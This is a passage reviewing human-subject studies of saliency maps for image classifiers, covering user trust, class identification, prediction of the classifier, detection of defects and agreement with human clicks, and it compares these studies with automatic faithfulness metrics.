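Maps can seem to help people judge a classifier's predictions when they only raise trust in it. Suppose people accept 70% of a classifier's right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. After a designer adds attractive maps, they accept 90% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. The gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so people are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. But if the classifier is right on 80 of 100 images, they now judge 78 predictions correctly instead of 66. A note stating that the classifier is usually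 right could have the same effect. If the researchers instead show equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the apparent benefit disappears, because people judge 60 of 100 correctly with or without the maps.

People's confidence in their own understanding is unreliable too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), 377 participants studied features that six vision transformers had learned. They saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded. The heatmaps were not input gradients. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

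Participants were most confident about DINOv2, a network trained without labels, with a confidence score of 3.68. But they were worst at locating its features, scoring 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for a supervised transformer of the same size. Their descriptions of DINOv2's features also agreed the least. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them therefore cannot replace checking what they have understood.

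### Naming the class from the map

In their work on Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs with two kinds of object, showed people a map for one of them, and asked which object the map depicted. People answered correctly more often with guided Grad-CAM than with guided backpropagation alone. This is unsurprising, since guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class. The test did not include plain gradients.

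A larger experiment in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a similar task. It had 200 participants from 21 countries and 50 photographs, each with at least two different objects. Participants saw each map without knowing its text prompt and chose the target from a list. They learned the correct answer only after choosing, and then assessed the map again. The order matters because someone who already knows that a map is for "dog" can easily find a dog in it. Each person saw 31 maps, including an easy one as an attention check, which 98% passed.

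In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heatmap next to an image with the less important parts masked, and had to name the object without a list to choose from. After answering, they saw the whole photograph with its label and chose the clearest heatmap. The experiment limited how much of the image each method could reveal, since seeing more of the object makes it easier to name.

These tasks reward maps that lead people to the object, which is not always what the classifier used. If a classifier recognises cats by their checked blankets, a faithful map uncovers the blanket, and nobody would answer "cat". A program that outlined whichever object the researcher named would get a perfect score without using the classifier.

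People would probably do poorly at identifying the class from plain gradients if they saw only absolute values, because much of the information about the class is in the signs. A fair test would therefore also need to include a display that shows the signs, perhaps after some blurring.

### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, counted a map as useful if it helped people predict the classifier's answers on new images. They recruited 1,150 people online and excluded those who failed attention checks or misunderstood the instructions, which left about 240 for each of three datasets. They split each dataset's participants into eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw maps from different methods, one of which plots the size of the plain logit gradient at each pixel.

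Every participant went through three sessions. In each, they studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without any maps. Leaving out the maps matters because a map could reveal the answer. If a program coloured every map red for one class and blue for the other, for instance, people would soon predict the classifier's answers perfectly without learning anything about how it works.

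One of the remaining groups saw no maps, and the other saw a control map that marks eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the classifier. The control tests whether simply seeing a map makes people pay closer attention.

The first dataset contained huskies and wolves, and the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second contained leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The third contained red foxes and kit foxes, which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused. For the huskies and the foxes, half the predictions that participants saw were wrong, so someone who always named the true animal would score 50%.

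The measure of usefulness is a ratio:

Utility = (accuracy of people trained with maps) / (accuracy of people trained without maps)

A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. People without maps averaged about 62% on the huskies and wolves, 75% on the leaves and 60% on the foxes. An asterisk marks results significantly better than those without a map.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
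|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Plain gradients tied for the lowest score on the huskies and wolves but were among the best methods on the leaves, where average accuracy rose from 75% to 85%. The leaf result is the clearest evidence from these studies that a plain gradient can help people understand a classifier. No method helped on the foxes. Colin and colleagues note that Shen and Huang also found such maps unhelpful on ImageNet in 2020.

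Colin and colleagues suggest that the right method depends on the size of the features. A gradient breaks up a large area, such as a background, into separate specks, so viewers can't tell whether the classifier used the whole area or some complicated combination of small details. Averaging the gradients or using a coarse heatmap solves this problem. The leaf classifier seemed to use veins or the edge of the leaf, which are narrow enough for a gradient to show but too narrow for Grad-CAM.

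This explanation is plausible, but Colin and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and the differences on the leaves are small. A utility of 1.13 instead of 1.10 is a difference of about two percentage points in accuracy, and by the third session the gradient and Grad-CAM groups both averaged 82.4%. The statistical tests compared each method only with having no map, so they show that plain gradients helped on the leaves, but not that they helped more than Grad-CAM.

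Participants shown the control map were less accurate than those shown no map on two datasets, but slightly more accurate on the leaves. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The safer conclusion is that merely showing a map does not improve accuracy as much as the better methods do.

A control can even reverse the result of a comparison. In an established test of how well people understand a network's features, participants study images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. An earlier study reported 83% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 80% for a vision transformer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about the feature. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they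 scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, because the weakly activating images still let them rule out an answer. The earlier study's accuracy exceeds these baselines by more for the transformer than for ResNet-50.

### Spotting a defective classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs from four breeds at a time, each with the classifier's prediction and a map made using plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

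Some classifiers had no defect. Others had learned to rely on the background, had been trained on wrong labels, had lost some of their trained weights, or were given unsuitable images. The table gives the median rating for three of these conditions.

| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
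| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers firmly rejected the classifiers with wrong labels, but most gave the predictions as their reason, and a tester can see that a breed name is wrong without looking at a map. The background defect is more informative because a classifier with this defect can still name the right breed when the background fits. For every kind of map, most testers said that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the classifier for sale.

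Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective classifiers from these maps. Their results for the background defect are somewhat more encouraging, at least for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, where the median rating dropped from 4 for the sound classifier to 2 for the defective one. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. But every tester saw the predictions as well as the maps, and without a group that saw only the predictions, we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the maps.

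The maps did contain the relevant information in a related experiment without participants. Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier was then 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals. Its plain-gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.62 with a mask that covered only the background, whereas random maps scored about 0. The testers' difficulty may therefore have been deciding what to do about a map that highlighted the wrong place.

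Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in the training set and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods they tested. The maps were so similar that even an attentive viewer could hardly use them to find the mislabelled images.

In these experiments the researchers knew the defect in advance. Adebayo and others concluded in 2022 that saliency maps may be ineffective when the user doesn't already know what false cue to look for.

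### Gradients and human clicks

Researchers can also compare the gradient with maps that people make themselves. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) did this for 84 networks in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. The human maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player marks the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object. The marked parts gradually appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object from them. A pixel's importance is the share of players who marked it.

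They computed the rank correlation between each network's plain-gradient maps and the human maps, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the players:

agreement = (average correlation with human maps) / 0.66

The highest agreement was 38%, for DenseNet-121, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%, the same as that of BagNet-33, which had an accuracy of 63%.

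People tend to click near the middle of a photograph, so Fel and colleagues also compared each human map with the average of all the human maps, which is the same for every photograph. The gradients of only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this average did.

Fel and colleagues interpret the falling agreement as a change in which parts of the image networks use. People marked faces on animals and useful parts on objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks used more of the surroundings. The agreement could also have fallen because the gradients changed in texture. The human maps are smooth, so speckle in the gradients lowers the correlation even if a network uses the same region as people. The amount of speckle depends partly on strides and pooling, which differ between networks. Fel and colleagues chose the plain gradient because it works for every network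 without settings to adjust, but that does not make it equally readable for all of them.

The partner in ClickMe was also a network, VGG-16, so players who wanted to win may have learned to mark the parts of an image that helped VGG-16 instead of the parts they would have needed themselves. This cannot fully explain the trend, because Fel and colleagues found the same trend with 200 photographs from Clicktionary, a similar game in which both players were people.

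In a further experiment that did not use gradients, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs in which only part of the important area was visible against random noise, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. They compared how quickly the accuracy of people and of networks rose as more of the area became visible. Again, more accurate networks tended to be less like people, and BagNet-33 was the most similar. This supports their interpretation, but a photograph with most of its pixels replaced by noise is unlike anything in a network's training data, which is the usual problem with deletion tests.

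They also trained networks to agree with people by penalizing differences between the gradient and the human map at several resolutions. For a vision transformer, agreement on photographs outside the training set rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy rose by 4%. The transformer also behaved more like people in the animal experiment, which was not part of its training.

As with robust training, the higher agreement reflects a change in the network, not a better explanation method. Agreement with human clicks measures how similar a network is to people, assuming the gradient describes the network well, so it cannot also test that assumption. An accurate explanation of a classifier that relies on blankets would score low.

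### Automatic scores and human performance

Researchers could skip most of these experiments if automatic metrics predicted how much a map helps people. Colin and colleagues compared the utility of their six methods with three faithfulness scores: deletion, insertion and μFidelity. None of the scores predicted utility. On the huskies and the leaves, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores.

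They cite a similar result from Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, who found in 2021 that scores based on human annotations of objects did not correlate with how well maps helped people make decisions. Biessmann and Refiano also reported in 2021 that quality metrics computed without people did not correlate with those based on human participants.

These results do not show that faithfulness is unimportant. Correlations across only six methods per dataset are imprecise, and on the leaves all six had utilities between 1.05 and 1.13, so there was little variation to predict. Deletion scores are also a poor measure of faithfulness, for the reasons that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their networks. Finally, a map has to be both faithful and readable to be useful. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but help nobody, and a simple map could mislead people even if they understood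 it at once.

To test readability, Colin and colleagues compressed each map as a JPEG and measured the file size, since simpler images produce smaller files. Simpler maps were more useful on the images of huskies and wolves. On the leaf images, there was no clear relationship between simplicity and usefulness, as one would expect if the useful features there were fine details.

Ratings of maps do not follow the automatic scores closely either. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports several scores for the three types of network whose maps the students rated. The table shows these scores for plain gradients on CIFAR-10, next to the students' average ratings for both datasets.

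| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ROAD (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

The standard network differs from the other two in sparsity, but this doesn't explain why students preferred the smoothed maps. The ROAD scores rise only slightly on CIFAR-10, and on Fashion-MNIST they hardly differ (0.22, 0.21 and 0.23), although the ratings differ by about a full point.

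Relative output stability ranks the standard network first on both datasets, while the students ranked it last. This score divides the relative change in a map by the change in the logits when the image changes slightly. Adversarial training makes the logits change less, which can worsen the score even if the map does not become less stable. The same study found that adversarial training made maps more stable when it compared them without dividing by the change in the logits.

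Colin and colleagues had more success with a measure of how alike the two classes look. They cut out the patches that each method marked as most important for each class and compared them using LPIPS. The more similar the patches were, the less useful the maps tended to be. The similarity was at least 0.378 for every method on the foxes, but 0.241 for Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves. They argue that a saliency map shows people where to look but not what to look for. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, a viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their shape, size or colour.

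This is probably part of the reason the maps failed on the foxes, but a map can have high similarity and still be useful. On the leaves, Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, higher than any method had on the foxes, and still helped people significantly. The measure also depends on the maps. A map that misses the distinguishing features will mark patches that look alike, so high similarity may result from a poor map rather than a limit on what any map could show.
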